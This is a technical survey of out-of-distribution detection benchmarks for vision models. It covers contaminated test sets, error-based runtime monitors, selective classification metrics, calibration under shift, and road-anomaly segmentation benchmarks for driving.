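On ImageNet, ASH beat softmax confidence, the simplest baseline, by more than ten points on far-OOD images but by only two on near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-10 it was the worst of the six. Combining ASH with a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of a photograph, gave the best near-OOD result, 82.2%, and scored 96.1% on far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied pictures makes a network rely less on spurious features, which unfamiliar images can also contain.

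A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still make many errors at a practical threshold. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists an AUROC of 85.2% for softmax confidence on the far-OOD sets, but an average FPR95 of 51.5%. Under OpenOOD's convention, the detector would have to flag about half of ordinary images to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

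### The leading scores in 2026

Scores on near-OOD images have hardly changed since 2024. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026) reports that published scores on ImageNet benchmarks reach 81.4% for near-OOD images and 96.5% for far-OOD images. The near-OOD figure is slightly below the result for ASH with AugMix.

Averages over several test sets can obscure poor results on individual sets. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (October 2026) includes results for Mahalanobis++, a newer version of the Mahalanobis score. With one ImageNet classifier, it averaged an AUROC of 91.3% and a false positive rate of 34.0% over five unfamiliar sets, but the false positive rate on individual sets ranged from 4.8% to 66.4%. The paper traces an inflated gain in detection to signs of which dataset an image came from, rather than to the novelty of the object.

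A test avoids that problem if its familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same collection. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026) takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set. Across 21 detectors and eight classifiers, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, whereas a good detector would score close to zero under either convention. Fi-ImageNet-1k was the hardest of the datasets tested for every classifier.

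Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also used a single collection. They built ImageNet-X by splitting ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 500 known and 500 unknown, and where they could, they put closely related categories on opposite sides of the split. For example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees, another dog breed, is unknown. They then tested nine detectors based on CLIP, the model trained on captioned images.

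On the usual far-OOD sets, all nine detectors scored between 90% and 95%, so the test hardly distinguished them. On ImageNet-X, which requires telling related breeds apart, they scored between 67% and 81%. NegLabel, which scored highest on the far-OOD sets at 94.8%, came eighth on ImageNet-X.

Small benchmarks also made outlier exposure, which means training on collected unfamiliar images, look more effective than it is. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compared the two fields' standard tests, which differ mainly in where the unfamiliar images come from. Detection tests take them from other datasets, while open-set tests hold out some categories of the same dataset. Methods that did well on one kind of test generally did well on the other.

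With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, outlier exposure combined with the maximum logit averaged 98.6% on six detection sets, compared with 94.4% after ordinary training. The paper then used larger tests with new categories, including species of bird and models of car and aircraft. On these tests, ordinary training averaged about 84%, and outlier exposure with photographs of scenes averaged about 81%. The paper attributes much of the earlier success to overlap between the training outliers and the test images. It is hard to collect outliers that cover every image a classifier with many categories might be given.

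### Known objects in the test sets

A detector can also score low because some test images are wrongly labeled as unfamiliar. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the popular sets of unfamiliar images used with ImageNet and found that many showed an object from one of ImageNet's own categories.

| Test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
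| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping labels. For example, Places has the category "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". In other cases, a known object happens to be in the picture, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

Contamination of the unfamiliar images with familiar objects can penalise the better model. One photograph showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet category, in front of oranges, which are in ImageNet. A strong classifier recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the test counted this as a failure to detect an unfamiliar image. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the photograph "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted this as a successful detection.

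This contamination affects OpenOOD v1.5, because SSB-hard is one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. A perfect detector that scored the contaminated images like ordinary ImageNet photographs would have an AUROC of about 79% on SSB-hard, since it would rank the clean 58.4% of the set correctly in every comparison with ImageNet photographs and the rest in only half. Even with a perfect score on NINCO, the other set, its near-OOD average would be about 90%. A detector can exceed that only by flagging pictures that do contain a known object. The best published near-OOD scores, about 82%, are therefore closer to the realistic maximum than they seem.

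*Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that removing contaminated images from 11 older test sets improved the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. The rate fell by 25.1 points for Species but only 0.7 for the iNaturalist plants, which had few known objects to begin with.

### ImageNet-O and NINCO

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-O as a companion to ImageNet-A. They started with a larger ImageNet collection of about 22,000 categories and removed the 1,000 standard ones. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned with high confidence to one of those 1,000 categories, and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One example is a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles the triceratops in the standard categories.

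Detection on ImageNet-O was close to chance at first, even for networks that were not used to select the images. Because the images, like those in ImageNet-A, were selected to be difficult, the score does not estimate how often a detector would miss a new object.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") in response to contamination. They chose 64 categories, mostly species of animals and plants, and inspected every picture themselves. Beside each image they saw a classifier's five best guesses, which reminded them of possible matches among the 1,000 known categories. They removed any picture with a known object, even a partly hidden one, and any doubtful case. The final set has 5,879 images.

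Because NINCO keeps its categories separate, it shows which objects a detector misses. The best combination in the study was a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs, this detector also accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions. Few people could tell those animals apart, but the detector also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

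Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 simple "unit tests" made of artificial images, such as the plain black or white frames that a failed or covered camera could produce. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey frame, while softmax confidence rejected them all. A detector that does well on unfamiliar animals can therefore miss a failed camera, and its average score on natural photographs would not reveal this.

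### A clean test from a sorting machine

Contamination does not explain all the weak results. Krumpl and colleagues built ICONIC-444, a dataset of more than 3.1 million images of small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. Its 444 classes are mostly foods such as nuts and grains. The team photographed one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs, so known and unknown objects did not mix.

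Twenty-two detectors were tested on two fairly small networks in four tasks, which ranged from distinguishing seven kinds of almond product to distinguishing 324 foods. The networks labelled 93% to 96% of the familiar items correctly. Near-OOD images showed other foods, and far-OOD images showed non-food items such as glass and stones.

GRAM was the best detector. It checks whether features in several layers of the network vary together as they did in training. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar items that each detector accepted while accepting 95% or 99% of the familiar ones.

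| Detector | Near, at 95% | Near, at 99% | Far, at 95% | Far, at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 43.8% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 57.9% |
| Softmax confidence | 68.8% | 87.8% | 60.7% | 82.5% |

Krumpl and colleagues argue for the stricter 99% point because a factory usually can't afford to throw away 5% of its good product. Although GRAM's AUROC on the far-OOD items was 94.0%, it accepted more than a third of them at the 99% point. In the almond task, it accepted 57.6% of the cigarette butts and 90.6% of the wood pellets even at the 95% point.

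GRAM detected ordinary photographs from ImageNet and other public collections almost perfectly. A factory's vision system is unlikely to encounter images such as landscapes, so these easy cases provide little evidence about its safety.

### Accepting the blurred dog

In the tests described so far, all the familiar images look like the training data. Full-spectrum detection also counts images with covariate shift as familiar, so a detector trained on dogs but not foxes must accept a blurred dog and still reject a fox. OpenOOD v1.5 adds ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C to the familiar images and leaves the unfamiliar ones unchanged.

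Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. MOS, which first sorts the categories into larger groups, lost the least on near-OOD images, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best near-OOD score, 69.7%, came from using SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, on a network trained with AugMix.

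The drop suggests that detectors respond partly to unusual appearance rather than to new objects. *ImageNet-OOD* supports this with images of new objects, chosen by hand to avoid unnecessary differences in appearance. Many modern detectors responded more to changes in appearance (covariate shift) than to new kinds of object (semantic shift), and much of their reported improvement disappeared on this set.

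OpenOOD's version of the test, though, adds drawings and corrupted pictures only to the familiar images. Noda and colleagues built ImageNet-FS-X with the same kinds of change in both the familiar and unfamiliar images, so a strange style no longer indicates whether an object is known. The nine detectors they tested lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points compared with ImageNet-X. The loss may be smaller because the comparison is fairer, but the models were also different. On satellite photographs, where both the type of building and the year could be new, all nine scored between 51% and 57%, barely better than guessing.

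A detector can get a low full-spectrum score and still behave safely. The ResNet-50 in OpenOOD's test labelled only 54.4% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, so many of the familiar images that a detector flagged were probably ones the classifier would have mislabelled. The test counts flagging such an image as an error, even though it catches a classifier mistake.

### The effect of the training recipe

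Most published detector scores for ImageNet come from one network, a ResNet-50 with its original training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the ImageNet photographs with varying recipes, using eight sets of unfamiliar images.

Detection improved with accuracy only up to the level of the original recipe, 76.2%. Below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, so accuracy barely predicted detection. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, for example, found that more accurate networks detected unfamiliar images better on small datasets but worse on large ones. Krumpl and colleagues reply that that study compared a narrow set of models and so missed the improvement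 at lower accuracies.

The same paper shows that a training recipe can improve accuracy but harm detection. Mixup trains a network on blends of two pictures, with the label divided between them. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8% but lowered the energy score's average AUROC from 94.5% to 83.5%. This is probably because a network trained to divide its confidence produces smaller maximum logits for familiar images, and the energy score relies on those being large. AugMix keeps each picture's label whole, which may be why it helped detection.

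In the ResNet-50 study, the type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of training recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. ASH, ReAct and the similar method SCALE did best, or nearly best, on the original recipe. Their designers probably developed them on networks trained that way, and newer recipes change the activations that these methods edit. SCALE still had the best average rank, but its results varied widely. GRAM ranked second and was steadier, losing only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed.

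### The effect of the architecture

Changing the type of network can matter even more. ASH led the 2024 results with a ResNet-50, scoring an AUROC of 95.7% on far-OOD images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* reports that ASH scores 51.6% with a vision transformer, about the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues tested transformers that were about five points more accurate than the ResNet-50 but had no clear advantage in detection. They suspect that researchers had tailored most detectors to convolutional networks.

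The ranking on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* is nearly the reverse of the 2024 ranking. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every classifier, while methods that edit activations or weights were the weakest group.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier argue that the features a network has learned matter more for detection than the formula that scores them. They compared a convolutional network trained from scratch with a fine-tuned vision transformer on four small datasets, and used statistical tests to find groups of detectors that tied for best. For images far from the training data, the leading detectors on the convolutional network used distances to class boundaries or to typical class features. On the transformer, the most consistent detectors were GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, and a method that measures how well an image's features can be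 reconstructed from a compressed version of them.

Their comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, because only the transformer was pretrained on a large collection. They acknowledge that it may have seen some of the "unfamiliar" categories during pretraining. The ResNet-50 study had tighter controls, and it suggests that detection depends on how well the features match the formula, not on the features alone. Under either explanation, a detector's published score may not hold for a different network, so the detector needs testing on the network that the product will use.

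## Should a monitor flag unfamiliar inputs or likely mistakes?

Benchmarks such as OpenOOD score a detector on how well it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, regardless of whether the classifier labels them correctly. A car's runtime monitor instead needs to catch unreliable answers. A classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly and still get a familiar one wrong.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
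|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | A car on a clear day, answer "vehicle" | A cyclist on a clear day, answer "pedestrian" |
| Unfamiliar image | A car in snow, answer "vehicle" | A sofa in the road, answer "vehicle" |

Suppose a network's training images include cyclists but no snow or sofas. The network correctly classifies a car in snow but misclassifies a cyclist and a sofa. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs flags the car and the sofa, while a monitor for likely mistakes flags the cyclist and the sofa. If the vehicle brakes whenever the monitor flags an input, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs causes needless braking in snow and gives no warning about the cyclist.

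### The case for flagging mistakes

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that researchers should judge monitors by the mistakes they catch. The argument has four premises:

1. A runtime monitor exists to stop wrong predictions before the rest of the system acts on them.
2. Unfamiliarity is a stand-in for error, which researchers adopted in the belief that a network knows what its training data contain.
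3. The stand-in fails in both directions, since networks get some unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong.
4. Testers can count errors directly, because they have labelled images and the model's predictions.

The paper defines the scope of a model f as the set of images it gets right, D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }, where Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor flags every image outside this set. Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes, so they can need different monitors.

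To test the third premise, the researchers simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by giving it the true source of every image. They tested two networks on three small-image datasets, each paired with nine sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The rest were errors on familiar images, which the detector accepted by design. It did worse on brightened, blurred or pixelated images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

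The share of errors a monitor catches also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of familiar images right, and one image in 100 shows a new object. In 10,000 images, there are 495 errors on familiar images and 100 on new objects. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only 17% of these errors.

The choice of target also changed which monitors looked best. Of the six monitors tested, Outside-the-Box caught the most mistakes but did not lead when the target was unfamiliar images. It draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them. When the researchers left out training images that the network got wrong, the share of mistakes the monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of its alarms were still correct.

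### A target that depends on the model

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Averly and Chao reach the same definition by considering the dispute about covariate shift. They accept an image if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept or reject every blurred photo of a dog, for example. Accepting them all makes sense only if the classifier gets them all right, and rejecting them all makes sense only if it gets them all wrong, but real classifiers get some right and others wrong.

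The number of correct answers lost by rejecting unfamiliar images depends on the classifier. In their results on ImageNet-R, the set of drawings and other renditions, a ResNet-50 labelled 36.2% of the images correctly, and a version of CLIP with a similar network labelled 60.6% correctly. Rejecting every rendition would discard CLIP's correct answers on 60.6% of the set, while accepting every one would let through its errors on the other 39.4%.

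Averly and Chao then compared five detectors on several ImageNet classifiers. Softmax confidence was the best at catching mistakes on ordinary photographs for every classifier, and generally the best on covariate-shifted images. No detector was consistently best on new objects. Accepting 95% of the photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, instead of 95% of all photographs, allowed a stricter threshold and improved every method's detection of new objects. Softmax confidence improved the most and then performed about as well as the newer detectors.

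They also report that more robust classifiers make it easier to separate right from wrong answers on shifted images. Part of this trend comes from their measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers accepted. On ImageNet-R, a detector that accepted every answer would score 53% with the ResNet-50 and 75% with CLIP, because CLIP is right more often.

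### A different objection to the usual detectors

Li and colleagues also think the usual detectors measure the wrong thing, but they assume a detector should estimate whether an image comes from a different distribution, rather than flag likely mistakes. Logits and features measure other things, such as uncertainty between the known labels, so combining them or refining the formulas still leaves some errors.

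Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is correct given limited data. Designers often estimate it from the disagreement among several plausible models and use it to detect unfamiliar images. But more training data narrows the range of plausible models without making new objects any more familiar. In one experiment with the classes airplane, dog and truck, detection got worse as the training set grew.

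The objection that low confidence also flags familiar images has less force against a monitor for mistakes. For example, low confidence on a photograph of a dog beside a cat is a false alarm if the aim is to find unfamiliar images, but a useful warning if the aim is to find images that the classifier may label wrongly.

Li and colleagues also see a conflict between recognising shifted images and flagging them. Engineers design and train networks to give the same answer when position or lighting changes. The better they succeed, the harder it is to tell from the network's output that the image has changed. For noisy images or scans from another hospital, Li and colleagues suggest that many users would rather have a correct answer than an alarm.

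### Objects with no correct label

The two definitions largely agree on objects outside the label list. A classifier with the labels vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle cannot label a sofa correctly. Averly and Chao count every such image as an error, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* does the same.

The same disagreement arises when testers judge the car's action instead of its label. Suppose the car labels the sofa "vehicle" and brakes. A test of braking counts this as a success and any alarm from the monitor as a false positive. But the model learned nothing about sofas in training and might classify the next one as a shadow. The car braked correctly by luck, which is a reason to flag the image. A large enough test would catch the failure on the second sofa, but testers can't collect every object that might fall onto a road. Counting mistakes is therefore a good way to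 judge a monitor only if the test images resemble the strange inputs the car will meet.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its output normally relies. Such a monitor could flag a prediction that is correct only by luck. The paper calls inputs that lead to such unsupported predictions "out-of-model-scope", but *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the term for images the classifier gets wrong. For landing systems, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the scope as the inputs on which a model is acceptably accurate. This description also suits models that output a position, for which engineers have to decide how large an error is acceptable.

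### Letting a model decline to answer

Selective classification applies the error-based view. The model answers if its confidence score reaches a threshold and declines otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering coverage usually lowers the risk, but every refusal has a drawback. In Thailand, for example, refusals sent patients to distant specialists.

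A risk–coverage curve plots the risk at every coverage. The area under it, AURC, summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. For N answers in order of falling confidence, Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, computes it as

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ,

where Rₖ is the share of errors among the k most confident answers.

Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, eight of them right, and two confidence scores rank the answers. Score A ranks the two errors second and tenth, and score B ranks them fifth and sixth.

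| Answers accepted | Coverage | Risk with A | Risk with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 7 | 70% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| 8 | 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Averaging each column gives an AURC of 20.3% for A and 14.9% for B. A perfect score would put both errors last and have an AURC of 3.1%.

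B has the better AURC, but A ranks the answers better overall. A places a random right answer above a random wrong one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for B (the AUROC for errors). A is also the better choice for a designer who needs 80% coverage, because its risk there is half of B's. A's AURC is worse because of one confident error, which counts heavily when the model accepts only a few answers.

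Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, identify this flaw and propose a replacement, AUGRC. It divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones, and then averages over coverage. If a is the classifier's accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

This gives 9% for A and 10% for B, so A now does better. AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or the ordering improves and the other stays the same.

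The flaw also affects real comparisons. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a method with higher accuracy and better ordering than a rival but a worse AURC. A few of the method's 446 errors were made with very high confidence, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A method can therefore get a worse AURC because of mistakes in the test set. Still, a designer who plans to accept only the most confident 20% of answers should care about high-confidence errors, and would choose B in the example. When designers know the coverage they need, the risk at that coverage is more useful than either average.

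They can also choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to find thresholds at which, with 95% confidence, the true error rate among accepted images would be at most 5%. On CIFAR-10, using a score similar to softmax confidence, the monitor could accept 84.8% of the test images, and the network misclassified 2.05% of those. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold on a simple feature-distance score could meet the target. The study used one network and one training run. The guarantee requires that future images come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it would not hold in fog if the labelled images were all taken in clear weather.

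### Detectors compared as failure detectors

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared how well methods from several fields caught a classifier's failures. The tests covered ordinary images, corruptions, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No method beat softmax confidence across the whole range, if softmax confidence includes a variant that averages the softmax over repeated runs with parts of the network switched off.

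The table compares plain softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer. It gives AURC in per cent, so lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, ordinary test | 8.6 | 18.8 |
| Lymph-node tissue, covariate shift | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Wildlife, new species | 26.7 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100, new objects from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |

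Methods designed to detect unfamiliar images did best when the new objects came from a very different collection. In tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that the scores would reflect how well each method handled the new objects.

Rounding can make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, many very high confidences round to exactly 1, which erases their order. For a transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for catching errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some published comparisons have probably underrated softmax confidence for this reason.

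Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure, so the flaw in AURC affects their rankings. When Traub and colleagues rescored 13 methods from the same benchmark with AUGRC, the top three changed on five of six datasets, so the exact order of methods is uncertain. The finding that the softmax baseline is strong is better supported, because Averly and Chao reached the same conclusion without using AURC.

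### When confidence stops matching accuracy

Some systems need more than a ranking. A planner that brakes when the chance of danger passes 10% needs a probability it can take at face value. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N)·|acc_b − conf_b|,

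where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b the share that are right and conf_b their average confidence.

Suppose a model gives six answers at 95% confidence and four at 60%. Five of the six and three of the four are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 11.7 and 15 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 11.7 + 0.4 × 15, or 13%. Now suppose fog leaves the confidences unchanged, but only three of the six and two of the four answers are right. The ECE rises to 31%.

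Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help choose which answers to reject. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number T to make the model more or less confident. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such methods rarely change the ranking of answers, so they do little to improve selective classification. Methods that use the network's features or combine several models can improve the ranking.

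A temperature fitted on clear images may also be wrong in fog. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues studied more generally how uncertainty estimates behave under shift. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), Mao, Wu and colleagues address the problem by letting the temperature depend on how unusual the image looks. They tested this on a small physical car driving round an indoor track about 20 metres long. A network predicted from the camera image whether the car would stay close enough to the centre line.

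An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal camera images, supplied the anomaly score ρ. It rebuilds unusual images poorly, so a large reconstruction error gives a high ρ. A second score, δ, measured unusual steering and motion. The corrected confidence is

p′ = sigmoid( logit(p) / T ), with T = T₀·exp(w₁ρ + w₂δ).

The logit turns a probability into log-odds, and the sigmoid turns log-odds back into a probability. T₀, w₁ and w₂ are fitted in advance. If the predicted chance of staying safe is 95% and the anomaly scores raise T from 1 to 2, the chance falls to 81%.

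Mao and colleagues tested the car in darkness and with blurred images, disturbed controls and processing delays, none of which they had used to fit the correction. Average ECE was 0.274 without correction, 0.218 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.184 with the best existing method. Their own method lowered it to 0.116, partly by averaging predictions over slightly altered copies of each image. The motion score δ added almost nothing, because a car with disturbed controls soon drifted to places where the camera images themselves looked unusual.

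The experiment suggests that a monitor can use unfamiliarity as evidence about likely mistakes. The predictor's confidence barely distinguished the disturbed runs from normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.83 for ρ. The system lowered its confidence according to how unusual an image was, rather than flagging every unusual image.

Lowering the predictor's confidence doesn't recover information the camera missed, though. In darkness, the original predictor's AUROC for telling safe from unsafe moments fell from 0.94 to 0.68. About 63% of the dark frames were safe, so a predictor that always output 63% would have had almost no calibration error but couldn't have picked out the dangerous frames. The temperature step also moves probabilities towards 50% but never past it. If the network wrongly gives a 95% chance of staying safe, the corrected probability will still be above 50%,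 so an alarm has to trigger at a threshold above 50% to catch the mistake.

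## Which benchmarks test vision for driving, medicine and other real uses?

A driving system has to locate objects, and a single label for the whole image doesn't do that. "Street" is a correct label for a picture of a dog standing in the road, but it doesn't show where the dog is. Many driving systems therefore use semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Researchers often train these networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in European cities with 19 labels, none of which fits an animal. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) includes an example in which a leading network labelled a tiger "person" with high confidence.

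An unknown object can also be a very small part of the scene. The road obstacles in one benchmark fill 0.1% of the image on average, which would be about 2,100 of the two million pixels in a Cityscapes photograph. The rest of the image may look familiar, so a single unfamiliarity score for the whole image could easily miss the object. Most driving benchmarks therefore require a score for every pixel.

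### Pasted objects and real ones

Photographs of strange objects on roads are scarce, so Blum and colleagues made many of their images by editing existing photographs. For Fishyscapes Static, they cut out objects from 12 classes absent from Cityscapes, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes, and pasted them into Cityscapes scenes at random sizes and positions. They also added artificial fog to some scenes, so that nobody could find the object just by comparing the picture with the original.

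A detector might respond to signs that an object was pasted in, instead of to the object itself. To check for this, Fishyscapes Lost & Found uses real photographs of small objects on streets and in car parks, 100 of them public and 275 kept secret for testing. Because teams submitted their software rather than their answers, Blum and colleagues could also run it on a third set, Fishyscapes Web, to which they planned to add new objects from the internet every three months. In 2019, none of the methods they tested was accurate enough for safety-critical use.

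*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) has two tasks, both using only real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of object that Cityscapes lacks, located anywhere in the picture. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images of things lying on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, some of them at night or in snow. Detectors are scored only on the road in RoadObstacle21 and should flag anything that blocks it, so there is no need to decide whether a rickshaw, for example, is a kind of car.

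### Pixel scores and object scores

Both benchmarks rank detectors by the area under the pixel-level precision–recall curve, often called average precision (AP). A detector that scored pixels at random would have an AP of about 0.3% on RoadObstacle21, where anomalous pixels are rare, and about 14% on RoadAnomaly21, where the objects are much larger.

*Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (2022) points out that pixel scores give more weight to near and large obstacles than to distant or small ones. The area an object covers in the picture falls with the square of its distance, so a crate 80 metres away, which the car still has time to avoid, covers a sixteenth of the pixels that it covers at 20 metres.

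Chan and colleagues therefore also count objects. They treat each connected patch of anomalous pixels as one component, whatever its size. For a real component k, let K̂(k) be all the predicted patches that touch it, and A(k) the pixels that belong to other real components. The overlap score is

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂(k)| / |(k ∪ K̂(k)) \ A(k)|,

where the bars count pixels. Suppose two crates of 1,000 pixels each stand almost side by side, and a detector covers both with a single patch of about 2,000 pixels. The ordinary overlap measure, intersection over union (IoU), gives each crate only 50%, but the sIoU is close to 100%. A driving system needs to know that the whole area is blocked, and the number of crates matters less.

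A real component counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ, and as missed otherwise. A predicted patch counts as a false alarm if the share of it that lies on real anomalies is τ or less. With TP components found, FN missed and FP false alarms, the object score is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP),

averaged over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

Suppose a photograph shows a cow that fills 99,000 pixels and a crate that fills 1,000. A detector outlines the cow perfectly, misses the crate and flags three 600-pixel patches of shadow.

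| Unit counted | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 98.6% |
| Objects | 1 | 1 | 3 | 33.3% |

The best method on RoadAnomaly21 in 2021 showed a similar gap, with a pixel AP of 85.5% and an average object F1 of 34.5%. With τ at 0.5, it missed 115 of the 262 objects and raised 421 false alarms. This count can be too harsh, because a detector that marks 40% of a tree stump counts as missing it, even though that would be enough for a car to brake in the right place. With τ at 0.25, the method still missed 85 objects.

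### Progress since 2021

Pixel-level scores are now close to the maximum. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) lists a best AP of 96.3% on RoadAnomaly21, from UNO, and 95.5% on RoadObstacle21, from its own method, SAFe. False alarms on the road have also become much rarer. With the threshold set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the leading method of 2021 flagged 0.8% of ordinary road pixels, while SAFe flags 0.04%. Because road pixels far outnumber obstacle pixels, the 2021 rate would produce almost three false pixels for every true one. SAFe's rate would produce about one for every seven.

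Object scores have improved too, but they are much lower. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), the best object F1 on RoadAnomaly21 is 48.7%. OoDIS, a newer benchmark that extends Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, requires a detector to outline each unknown object separately. SAFe has the highest AP on the OoDIS road obstacles, at only 41.7%. Some of the shortfall comes from inexact outlines, since SAFe's AP rises to 66.7% when an overlap of half counts as a match.

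SAFe fits normalizing flows, the density models described earlier, to features from DINOv3. The flows score each location separately, so scores can vary within one object. SAFe therefore uses a second large model, SAM3, to divide the picture into segments, and averages the scores within each segment. It then lowers the score to the picture's minimum wherever SAM3 recognises road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky.

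On the public Lost & Found images, these two steps raised SAFe's AP from 60.4% to 81.3%, and UNO's from 81.8% to 89.1%. But SAFe's false positive rate at 95% detection also rose, from 2.5% to 11.0%, possibly because an obstacle that SAM3 mistakes for road gets the lowest score in the image. SAFe is also currently far too slow for driving. It takes 7.7 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in that time.

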